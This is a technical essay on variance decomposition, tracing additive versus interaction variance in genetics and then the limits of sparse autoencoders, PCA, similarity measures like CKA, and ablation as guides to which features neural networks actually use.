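Interactions between genes behave similarly. Huang and Mackay coded each of two genes as −1, 0 or 1 and multiplied the codes. If the trait equals this product and the more common version of each gene has a frequency of 0.9, additive terms fitted first explain 88% of the variance. If the two genes contribute equally and additively to the trait, the product explains 88% when it is fitted first. At a frequency of 0.5, each code averages zero and both figures drop to zero, just as the gate in an earlier section had no main effects when both its inputs averaged zero.

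Huang and Mackay then simulated traits that depended on 1,000 genetic variants in 5,000 individuals. Each of the three codings almost always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance, however the genes acted. Among codings that didn't match how the genes acted, the additive one did best, probably because it doesn't require a guess about which version is dominant or which genes interact.

Huang and Mackay also analysed the heights of 5,497 unrelated people, treating the rarer version of every variant as recessive and pairing variants at random. Despite these arbitrary choices, the dominance and interaction codings were each estimated to explain a substantial share of the variance, and more than the additive coding, though with a sample of this size the differences may be noise. Anyone who takes a large additive variance as evidence that genes act additively would have to accept the large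 dominance variance as evidence that they don't. Huang and Mackay reject both inferences and describe their alternative codings as useless except to make this point. Lewontin had already objected that interacting genes can produce mostly additive variance. Huang and Mackay showed that other codings would have the same advantage if they came first in the decomposition.

### What additive variance predicts

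Breeders have a good reason to put the additive term first. A parent passes on one copy of each gene, which breaks up most of the combinations that made the parent unusual, so offspring mainly inherit the additive part. The expected response to one generation of selection is

$$R = h^2 S,$$

where $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average and $h^2$ is the additive variance divided by the total variance of the trait. If $h^2$ is 0.4 and the parents are 5 cm taller than average, their offspring will be about 2 cm taller. This prediction does not require knowing how any gene works. Huang and Mackay accept this use of additive variance and object only to reading mechanisms from it.

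Additive variance is usually large in experiments too. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* (Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues, 2015) reports measurements of 20 growth traits in 4,390 offspring of a cross between two yeast strains. Additive effects typically explained 43% of the variance, and interactions between pairs of genes explained 9%. The largest additive effect of a single location in the genome explained 26% of a trait's variance, and the largest interaction explained 3.3%. If anything, these traits should overstate interactions, because the researchers preferred ones for which earlier data allowed for interactions.

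A cross between two strains is a fairer test than a human population, because each parent's version of a gene is about equally common. The additive and interaction terms are then nearly uncorrelated, so the order in which they are fitted hardly matters. But a large additive share does not show that the genes act additively. Suppose a strain grows only if it has the right version of two genes. A quarter of the offspring grow, and the variance is 3/16. Each gene alone accounts for 1/16 and the interaction for the last 1/16, so two thirds of the variance is additive even though neither gene has any effect without the other. If all the interactions in the yeast cross were of this kind, their 9% of the variance would come with another 18% of additive variance from the same pairs of genes. Bloom and colleagues warn that interactions can be important to how genes work even when they explain little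 variance.

A more varied population has a wider gap between total and additive heritability. For *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (2026), Cromie, Lo and colleagues bred 9,344 yeast strains from eight founders and measured their growth in ten conditions. All genetic differences together explained 95–99% of the variance, but additive effects explained only 38% in rich medium and 76% in cadmium, the highest of the ten conditions. Strong pairwise interactions were rare, however. Most of those the researchers detected explained 1–2% of the variance, and adding interactions to the models barely improved predictions for strains not used to fit them. The gap could come from very many small interactions, from interactions among three or more genes, or from the additive model itself, which allowed only two versions of each genetic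 marker even though the population had eight founders.

Their work on one gene shows why measuring explained variance can't replace an intervention. Among strains grown on galactose, the gene *GAL3* explained 42% of the variance in growth, and strains that inherited the gene from either of two founders grew poorly. Those two founders shared only one DNA change in the gene that the other six lacked, so it seemed the likely cause. But reversing that change had no effect, and the researchers found that each founder had a different mutation that disabled the gene.

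### Sparsity narrows the choice

An SAE can do better than PCA on two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart. If the features are usually zero and seldom active together, most non-zero activations lie along $w_1$ or $w_2$. A dictionary with those two columns can reconstruct each of these activations with one active entry, but PCA needs two components. So the limit on active entries provides information that variance doesn't.

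Sparsity can also favour the wrong decomposition. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) describes a problem called *feature absorption*, which arises when one feature implies another. Suppose a network writes $w_{\text{mammal}} + w_{\text{pig}}$ whenever a text mentions a pig. A dictionary with the columns $w_{\text{mammal}}$ and $w_{\text{pig}}$ needs two active entries to reconstruct this, while one with the columns $w_{\text{mammal}}$ and $w_{\text{mammal}} + w_{\text{pig}}$ reconstructs it equally well with one. In the second dictionary, the "mammal" entry stays at zero for pigs, so ablating it would not remove the idea of a mammal from sentences about pigs.

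Karvonen and colleagues also mention the extreme case of a dictionary of unlimited size, which could store a separate column for every activation. It could rebuild each activation perfectly with a single active entry, but nobody would learn anything from it.

### Known features that dictionaries miss

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model to check a dictionary against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature had a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and about 20 were active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with matching settings of 3,200 columns and 20 active entries. They counted a feature as recovered if some column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it.

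In the more realistic version, the most common features were active in one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%.

These percentages count rare and common features equally. With this range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all the activity, and the most common 43% produce almost 99%. The SAEs mainly recovered the most common features. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from missing rare features, which a dictionary can omit with almost no loss of explained variance.

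The version of the experiment in which every feature was equally common is better evidence that a wrong decomposition can explain much of the variance. The same three types still explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the features.

Part of the explanation is that 3,200 columns are a lot for 100 dimensions. By a rough calculation, picking the best match from 3,200 random columns 20 times in a row could explain about 90% of the variance of a random vector. With the sizes that Korznikov and colleagues used for the language model Gemma-2-2B (73,728 columns, 160 active entries and 2,304 dimensions), the figure is about 70%. Real SAEs choose their entries less carefully, and real activations are not random, but a wrong dictionary can probably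 explain less of the variance in Gemma than in the synthetic data.

Results also depend on the structure of the features. Korznikov and colleagues tested the same four types on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose features are correlated and partly hierarchical. With 20 active entries, they obtained:

| SAE type | Variance explained | Average best similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
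| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.31 |

They read these results as confirming that recovery is poor, which is true for three of the types. The ranking by variance explained matches the ranking by recovery, so in this test variance explained was a good guide to which dictionary was better, though not to how good any of them was. TopK's lead may not extend to real models, where Korznikov and colleagues found that it had no clear advantage over versions of itself with random parts.

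### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, they compared ordinary SAEs with three versions with restricted training. In the *frozen decoder*, the columns are random and fixed, and the encoder learns which ones to use. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the columns can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In the *frozen encoder*, fixed random weights determine what activates each entry, and only the thresholds and columns are trained.

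They scored each version on variance explained and on three other measures. For interpretability, one language model describes what activates an entry, and the score is how accurately another model predicts from that description which passages activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the single best entry identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. For causal editing, the researchers copy some entries from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still associates it with the French language.

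The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The other results for BatchTopK in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B were:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

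Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE on both. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines, and each baseline did clearly worse on the other test. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It was better in all 30 on variance explained, which therefore distinguished trained dictionaries from partly random ones more reliably than probing or editing did.

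The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A column that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can still reach about 0.6 with any direction that training favours. Both decoder baselines also have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each entry is active, and the interpretability and probing scores depend mostly on this timing. The frozen encoder is the strictest test of whether random activation patterns are enough, and only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

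Still, a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.3 with an arbitrary direction, lowered the editing score only to 0.68. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the individual columns are the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

### Different runs find different features

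If an SAE found the features that a model uses, retraining it from a different random start should give the same ones. In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which is mainly about dictionaries trained on output effects, reported that its results were robust across two random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used larger dictionaries and found much less agreement. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with similarities of at least 0.7.

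By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so another run may not find a feature even if it is interpretable. Older ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

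Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations to find out what the disagreement consists of. About half of the learned features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These unstable features were usually rare and responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing a random sample of them had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's loss than removing a quarter as many stable ones. (The few dozen unstable features that a dominant first principal component creates can have very large effects, as Delisle and Tan found, but a random sample would contain few of them.)

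The unstable features differed from run to run, but they occupied largely the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The learned features for the other 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions in a plane can rebuild the same activations. This is the same rotation problem, but limited to the part of the space where too many features share too few dimensions. The experiment shows that this can make features unstable, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

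Dictionaries that explain the same variance can also differ in how reproducible they are. A TopK and a JumpReLU SAE each explained 90.2% of the variance, but 11.8% of the TopK features were unstable compared with 3.8% of the JumpReLU ones. Raising the number of active entries in TopK from 32 to 80 increased the variance explained from 86.2% to 90.2% but lowered the proportion of stable features from 62% to 50%.

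Training on more data makes SAEs agree more, but agreement improves more slowly than reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered nearly as much of the loss as the reference. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of features shared with the reference was only 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Given Paulo and Belrose's results, two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens might not agree on much more than that. The true agreement may be even lower, because the runs seem to have started from the same random weights. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be an unlikely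 coincidence.

They also prove that the dictionaries will converge as the data grows if several conditions hold, including that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its columns. If many dictionaries are equally good, as in the plane, no amount of data will determine which one is learned. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

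Testing whether features are reproducible can at least reveal that a dictionary is meaningless. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any learned features were stable, but many had high interpretability scores.

### Does better reconstruction improve anything else?

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures and found that SAEs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best types but led on five of the eight measures, including absorption, sparse probing and causal editing. Larger dictionaries recovered more of the loss and had more interpretable features, but in most SAE types they also absorbed more features and separated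 concepts less cleanly.

Some of this mismatch may be due to the other measures. Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against using two of the five on which Matryoshka SAEs had led. Both test whether removing a few entries removes one concept and leaves others alone. In some settings, their scores fell as training continued. On one of them, a perfect dictionary of synthetic features also scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

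Sparse probing did better, in that its scores on synthetic data rose with the recovery of the true features. But the scores were too close to the maximum to separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones. In one version of the test, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test is also noisy. Chanin estimated that two single runs of the one-entry version on a real SAE must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their best baseline is about that size.

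Reconstruction error distinguished SAEs more clearly than any of the other measures did. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three random starts each, and on several measures, the best SAE was different for each start. Small differences on these measures are therefore poor evidence that reconstruction and usefulness conflict. The difference in absorption is stronger evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical SAEs beat the other types by 30–40% on it.

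## Training gives features unequal variance even when they do equal work

Even if a researcher could identify a network's true features and give each one its own direction, a feature's share of the variance could still be a misleading measure of its importance. Training can make the activations vary ten times as much with one feature as with another, even when the output depends equally on both. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained to output features that researchers chose.

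### One easy feature and one hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks with four hidden layers on random strings of bits. Each network had two outputs, one trained to copy a particular input bit and the other to give the parity of four other bits (whether an odd number of them were ones). The remaining bits were noise. Parity is hard to learn because flipping any one of the four bits changes it, so knowing only three of them doesn't help predict it.

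The networks learned to copy the bit almost immediately and learned the parity much later. By the end of training, they made no errors on either, even on new strings. Each feature then determined one of the two outputs, so their roles were equivalent.

To measure a feature's share of the variance, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value, and computed its R-squared on new inputs. (A probe does the reverse.) For a feature that is present on half the inputs, the regression predicts one average activation when the feature is present and another when it is absent. If $\Delta$ is the vector from one average to the other, the share is

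$$\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{4\,\mathrm{tr}(C)}.$$

At the last hidden layer, which feeds the two outputs directly, the copied bit explained over 50% of the variance and the parity only around 5%, according to the 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues. A tenfold difference in variance means that $\Delta$ is about 3.2 times as long for the copied bit. The output weights can compensate for this. If they are 3.2 times as large along the parity's direction, both features move their outputs by the same amount, because the parity's tenfold higher squared sensitivity offsets its lower variance.

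A plot of the two leading principal components showed only the easy feature, and the parity appeared along the third. When the researchers gave the network more bits to copy, each extra bit moved the parity about one component later, so with four easy features it appeared along the sixth. When they rebuilt the activations from two components, the network still copied perfectly but its parity output fell to chance, where it stayed until they kept at least four. A real model with hundreds of easy features could push a hard one to a much later component.

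These measurements are correlational, so Lampinen and colleagues also intervened. They shifted the activations by positive and negative multiples of a feature's $\Delta$ and checked whether the outputs changed. Moving along the copied bit's $\Delta$ flipped that output on every input and never changed the parity output. Moving along the parity's $\Delta$ likewise flipped only the parity output, except that extremely large changes also disturbed the copying. Flipping the parity output took smaller changes than flipping the copied bit, as expected from the difference in sensitivity.

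### Why the easy feature gets more variance

The variances differ partly because the network learns the easy feature first. But the copied bit's variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered copying, and it grew fastest while the network was getting better at the parity. Most of the units that ended up carrying the most information about the parity were ones that had initially varied most with the copied bit, and their variation with that bit grew too. So a feature's variance can rise because the network is learning a different feature.

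To separate learning order from difficulty, the researchers trained some networks on the parity alone before adding the copying task. This narrowed the gap, but the copied bit still explained more of the variance.

A network can also represent a nonlinear feature in more ways than a linear one. To report whether exactly one of two bits is on, for example, a network could detect "at least one is on" and "both are on" and subtract the second from the first, or it could detect "only the first is on" and "only the second is on" and add them. Both methods work, but they produce different activations, and a regression on the final answer misses the variance from the intermediate steps. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variance was explained jointly by all possible patterns of the hard feature's inputs, such as the sixteen patterns for a parity of four bits.

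When the network learned both tasks at once, the easy feature explained much more variance even by this measure. The gap disappeared only when the network learned the hard feature first and the researchers counted all the patterns. But that comparison favors the hard feature. The patterns explained more variance than the copied bit even in an untrained network, so some of the variance they explain has nothing to do with computing a parity.

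How common a feature is also affects its variance. In another experiment, some labels were positive on half the inputs and others on only a tenth. The rarer features had less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, though the networks again made no errors. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because they get more training on them. Some of the difference would exist even if both features had the same $\Delta$, because a feature present on a tenth of inputs has a variance proportional to $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, which is 64% less than the $0.25$ for a feature present on half.

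The easy feature's advantage was larger in deeper networks and hardly depended on their width. But with moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance under several common optimizers, including Adam. This reversal happened only at the very end of training. Before then, the easy feature still dominated, even though the network was already good at both tasks.

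### Transformers and image models

Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes out the labels one by one. Their image models classified the colour, texture and shape of objects. The features with the most variance differed from one model and layer to the next:

| Task | Where in the network | Feature with the most variance |
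|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | End of encoder | Maximum nesting depth |
| Nested brackets | End of decoder | Type of the first bracket |
| English sentences | End of encoder | Sentence structure |
| English sentences | End of decoder | Which nouns appear |
| One object in an image | Convolutional network | Colour |
| One object in an image | ResNet | Shape |

In the decoders, simpler features usually explained more variance, as in the bit-string networks. Features that the model had to output early also explained more variance than those it output later. So did features with more possible values. For example, the identity of the subject noun explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because each possible noun needs its own output. The pattern was often different in the encoders. For example, a bracket string's nesting depth explained more variance than the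 type of its first bracket, even though the depth depends on the whole string.

The clearest reversal is in the ResNet, an image network with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, as in a transformer. Colour was the easiest property for it to learn and shape the hardest, but shape had the most variance. When the images contained two extra objects that the model had to ignore, colour and texture overtook shape. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that residual connections favour features spread over a large area, though they made no difference in the bit-string networks.

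A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that hard features always have too little variance, because the direction of the bias depends on the architecture, the layer and the other features the network has to output. All these models were small, and their features were statistically independent by design. Lampinen and colleagues cite concurrent work by Fel and colleagues on image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, where simpler features tended to appear earlier and to be more important to the classifier's decisions. If so, variance may be a better guide to importance in realistic models than in an experiment that makes all the features equally important.

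### Is it a bias or a real difference?

One reply is that "bias" is the wrong word, because unequal variance reflects a real difference in how the network computes the two features. For example, a feature with a short $\Delta$ is easier to flip, so noise is more likely to change the network's answer. Variance also affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a finished network's activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were strong predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

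In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues grant much of this reply but answer that inferences from the leading components are biased whatever one calls the activations. The reply also doesn't explain why training order affects the features' shares of variance. Networks that learned the parity first gave the same answers as the others but had different shares. Perhaps they used a somewhat different method. Even so, the share reflects the method and how it was learned, not how much the outputs depend on the feature.

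Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far a task determines a network's activations, using a network simple enough to analyze exactly. It has two layers and no nonlinearity, so its hidden activation is $W_1x$ and its output is $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but not the output. The earlier example in which one coordinate grew a hundredfold while its weight shrank is a special case. This gave Braun and colleagues enough freedom to arrange the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still performed its task perfectly.

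In practice, training favors some of these solutions over others. Braun and colleagues prove that good generalization and robustness to noisy inputs leave the hidden activations largely unconstrained, but that robustness to noise in the weights requires the activations to be arranged in a way that reflects the task. So the geometry of the activations can have a computational purpose even though the network's function alone does not determine it.

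This supports the reply in general, but it does not explain the ten-to-one ratio. Braun and colleagues give a formula for the solution that keeps the hidden activations and output weights as small as possible. If a linear network has two uncorrelated outputs of equal size, the formula gives them equal shares of the hidden variance. The inequality in the bit-string networks probably comes from something the linear case lacks, such as computing a parity in the earlier layers or the order in which the network learned its tasks.

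### Comparing one network with another

Researchers often ask whether two networks, or a network and a brain, process information in the same way. They can't compare the two systems directly because the units don't correspond. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) instead measures how far apart each system's activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists of distances.

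Unequal variance distorts comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on an easy task, a hard task or both. Networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained on only the easy task and very different from those trained on only the hard task. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks that computed easier features of the same inputs.

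Neuroscientists often treat the match between two individuals' brains as the highest score a model could reasonably reach. By that standard, the easy-task networks would be excellent models of the hard-task networks, even though they cannot do the hard tasks.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is a similar measure that tabulates the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs, one table per network, and scores how well the two tables agree on a scale from 0 to 1. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations of the two networks, with one row per input, then

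$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a network's activations contain just two independent features, one with ten times the variance of the other. Its CKA with a network that has only the first feature is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.995. With a network that has only the second, it is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.10.

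Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much of a layer they could delete before CKA changed substantially. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, and removed its principal components one at a time, starting with the lowest-variance ones. They counted a change as substantial once the CKA distance between the damaged layer and the original exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random initial weights. This happened only after they had deleted 97% of the components, leaving about 23 of 768. By then, a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

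Two other measures passed the yardstick sooner. *Orthogonal Procrustes* rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. It passed the yardstick after about 85% of the components had been removed, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. PWCCA, a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis, passed it at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. But PWCCA is too sensitive to differences that matter little. It found a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models from different random starts than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

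Ding and colleagues also calculated how well each measure's distances ranked differences in performance. A perfect ranking would score 1:

| What differed | Performance measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Accuracy on unusual sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |

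CKA was the best of the three when representations differed mainly by layer, so its emphasis on high-variance components is not always a drawback. Like any probing results, these do not establish that BERT itself uses the deleted components.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one of the five sets of recordings, the monkeys had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The artificial data reached a CKA close to 1 while a classifier was still less accurate on it than on the real recordings at telling which of the two the monkey was judging. CKA rose mainly because the artificial data matched the leading components.

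They also derived the reason. Suppose one principal component, number $k$, is replaced by noise of equal variance. The similarity between the original and the altered data is then approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

Normalized Bures similarity (NBS) is closely related to the Procrustes distance. Replacing a component with noise lowers NBS by that component's share of the variance. CKA squares the variances first, so a small component counts for even less. In the earlier table of two components, the one with 1% of the activation variance produced 90% of the variance in the output. Replacing it with noise would leave CKA at 0.9999 and NBS at 0.99. The angular Procrustes score, which Cloos and colleagues calculate from the angle whose cosine is the NBS, would fall to 0.91.

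More recent work supports this account of CKA. *Geometric Stability* (2026) added small amounts of noise outside the subspace that held 90% of the variance, and CKA stayed above 0.999. In LLaMA2 chat models, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the CKA between layers depended largely on the three leading components. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that CKA can also be too low, since enough irrelevant noise can push it close to zero for two networks whose useful activity is identical.

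Similar activations can still be informative. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that two representations that are similar in a strict sense, based on how well the whole input can be reconstructed from them, are also similar for every task that depends on the input. The reverse does not hold, because two networks can perform the same task while discarding different irrelevant details. A CKA of 0.99 does not meet this strict standard, because a small component can still be missing.

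### Structure that the model never uses

The parity had a large effect and little variance. Some interpretability researchers worry more about the opposite case, in which activations have conspicuous structure that has no effect. They argue that any method that analyses one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find "features of the activations" and not features of the model. The argument has three premises:

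1. Activations are calculated from the input, so they inherit regularities of the data, including ones that no later layer depends on.
2. PCA, SAEs and similar methods look for a compact description of the activations, so they describe those regularities too.
3. What separates the used structure from the unused is how later layers respond, and the activations at one layer do not contain that information.

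Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. A researcher who plotted the activations would find the curve and might think it important, although the network would compute the same function if its inputs did not lie on the curve. The bit-string networks' activations also contained unused structure. Up to 45% of the variance in their last hidden layer belonged to neither of the features they output.

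Computation can also produce variance that later layers don't use. Suppose ten neurons each apply a simple bent-line function to a number $x$, and the next layer adds their outputs with fixed weights to approximate $x^2$. The next layer uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space. PCA won't necessarily find that direction, because the next layer's weights define it and PCA uses only the activations. A researcher could find it from the weights in this example, but a large layer may compute thousands of such functions with overlapping sets of neurons, which would make this harder.

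Even when the model uses the structure, a method may divide it differently than the model does. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four columns can give each combination, such as "red square", its own column, and then needs one active entry per object instead of two. Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations, though. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, describing every combination takes nine entries, while describing colours and shapes separately takes six. The argument's proponents accept this, but argue that the sparser description may not be the one the model uses.

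The simplest objection from critics is that an intervention can tell the two kinds of structure apart. If deleting the curve changes nothing, the model was not using it. This test works for a candidate that someone has already found, but proponents reply that a direction merely close to the model's own feature would also pass. Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers usually choose what to intervene on using PCA, regression or clustering, so a feature those methods miss may never be tested. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm another's contribution.

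Critics also object that a different division of the same content may still be useful. Together, "red square" and "red circle" cover everything red, so a researcher could add up their effects to get the effect of redness. The proponents answer that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which describe the activations without error, yet the field moved on from neurons because they were hard to understand. The critics reply that SAE features are easier to understand, since people can often put them into words. The two sides disagree partly because they have different goals. A division that the model doesn't use can still provide a readable inventory of what a layer contains, but it isn't good enough for predicting the effect of changing the model.

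Critics also point out that the examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Proponents agree that their case is suggestive but not decisive. Gerasimov and colleagues found interpretable features in a GPT-2 with random weights. This supports the proponents' case because the network had learned nothing, so the features must have come from the text and the architecture. In trained models, tests of SAEs with random parts give more mixed results.

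Information about how the model responds can help in principle. Shi and colleagues describe a mathematical result in which an algorithm recovers the hidden directions of a certain kind of function, even when there are more directions than dimensions, because it can choose the inputs and observe the outputs. An SAE is normally trained only on a sample of activations. The proponents recommend methods that use several layers or gradients, or that decompose the weights instead, but they accept that existing versions of these methods don't remove every problem. For example, if a layer only rotates the curve, a dictionary trained on the activations before and after that layer will still find the curve in both.

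In the most extreme case, a system's activations could reveal almost nothing about its computation. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, which anyone with the key can decrypt to get the ordinary calculation's result for that step. Without the key, PCA and linear probes would find nothing useful, even though the system uses the hidden values at every step. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar limits may push trained networks towards simpler representations. Many successful interventions on linear directions in language models fit that suggestion, but they can't rule out further computation in a form nobody has thought to look for.

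## What ablation and patching measure, and where they mislead

An intervention can distinguish structure that a network uses from structure that it only carries. But a researcher who removes a component has to put some other value in its place, and the measured effect depends on that value. The philosopher Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, makes the same point about causes in general. He argues that the analysis of variance cannot measure the strength of a cause, because a cause is only ever strong or weak compared with some alternative. He defines its strength as

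$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W),$$

where $C_1$ is the actual level of the cause, $C_0$ is the level to compare it with (the *contrast*), $W$ is the background conditions, and $E$ is the resulting level of the effect.

His example is a field with three fertilisers and three plant breeds in equal proportions. Average heights are 80, 50 and 20 for the fertilisers and 55, 50 and 45 for the breeds, so the fertilisers account for 97% of the variance between the combinations. Giving the best fertiliser to half the plants instead of a third would add 7.5 to the average height, while growing the best breed on two thirds of the field instead of a third would add 2.5. But if the farmer could give the best fertiliser to only 40% of the plants, or grow the best breed on the whole field, the fertiliser would add 3 and the breed 5, although the analysis of variance would still rank fertiliser first.

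Ablation and patching measure a difference of the form Northcott describes. $C_1$ is the component's value on the present input, $C_0$ is the value the researcher substitutes, and $W$ is the input and the rest of the network. The researcher chooses the contrast by setting $C_0$ to zero, the component's average value, or its value on another input.

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, often takes as his contrast a neutral level, at which the property in question is completely absent. Zero is a neutral level of fertiliser, but it may not be neutral for a coordinate in a network. Suppose a network added 10 to some coordinate on every input and the next layer's constant term compensated. The output would stay the same, but setting the coordinate to zero would now have a different effect.

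### What each test measures

Let $c$ be the coordinate of an activation along some direction, with mean $m$ and variance $\lambda$, and let $s$ be the output's sensitivity to it. If $s$ is roughly constant, replacing $c$ with $c'$ changes the output by $s(c'-c)$. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives:

| Test | Replacement value | Average squared effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | $m$ | $s^2\lambda$ |
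| Resample ablation | Value from a random input | $2s^2\lambda$ |
| Zero ablation | 0 | $s^2(\lambda + m^2)$ |
| Push of fixed size | $c + \varepsilon$ | $s^2\varepsilon^2$ |
| Patching from a chosen input | That input's value, $c'$ | $s^2(c'-c)^2$, for that pair |

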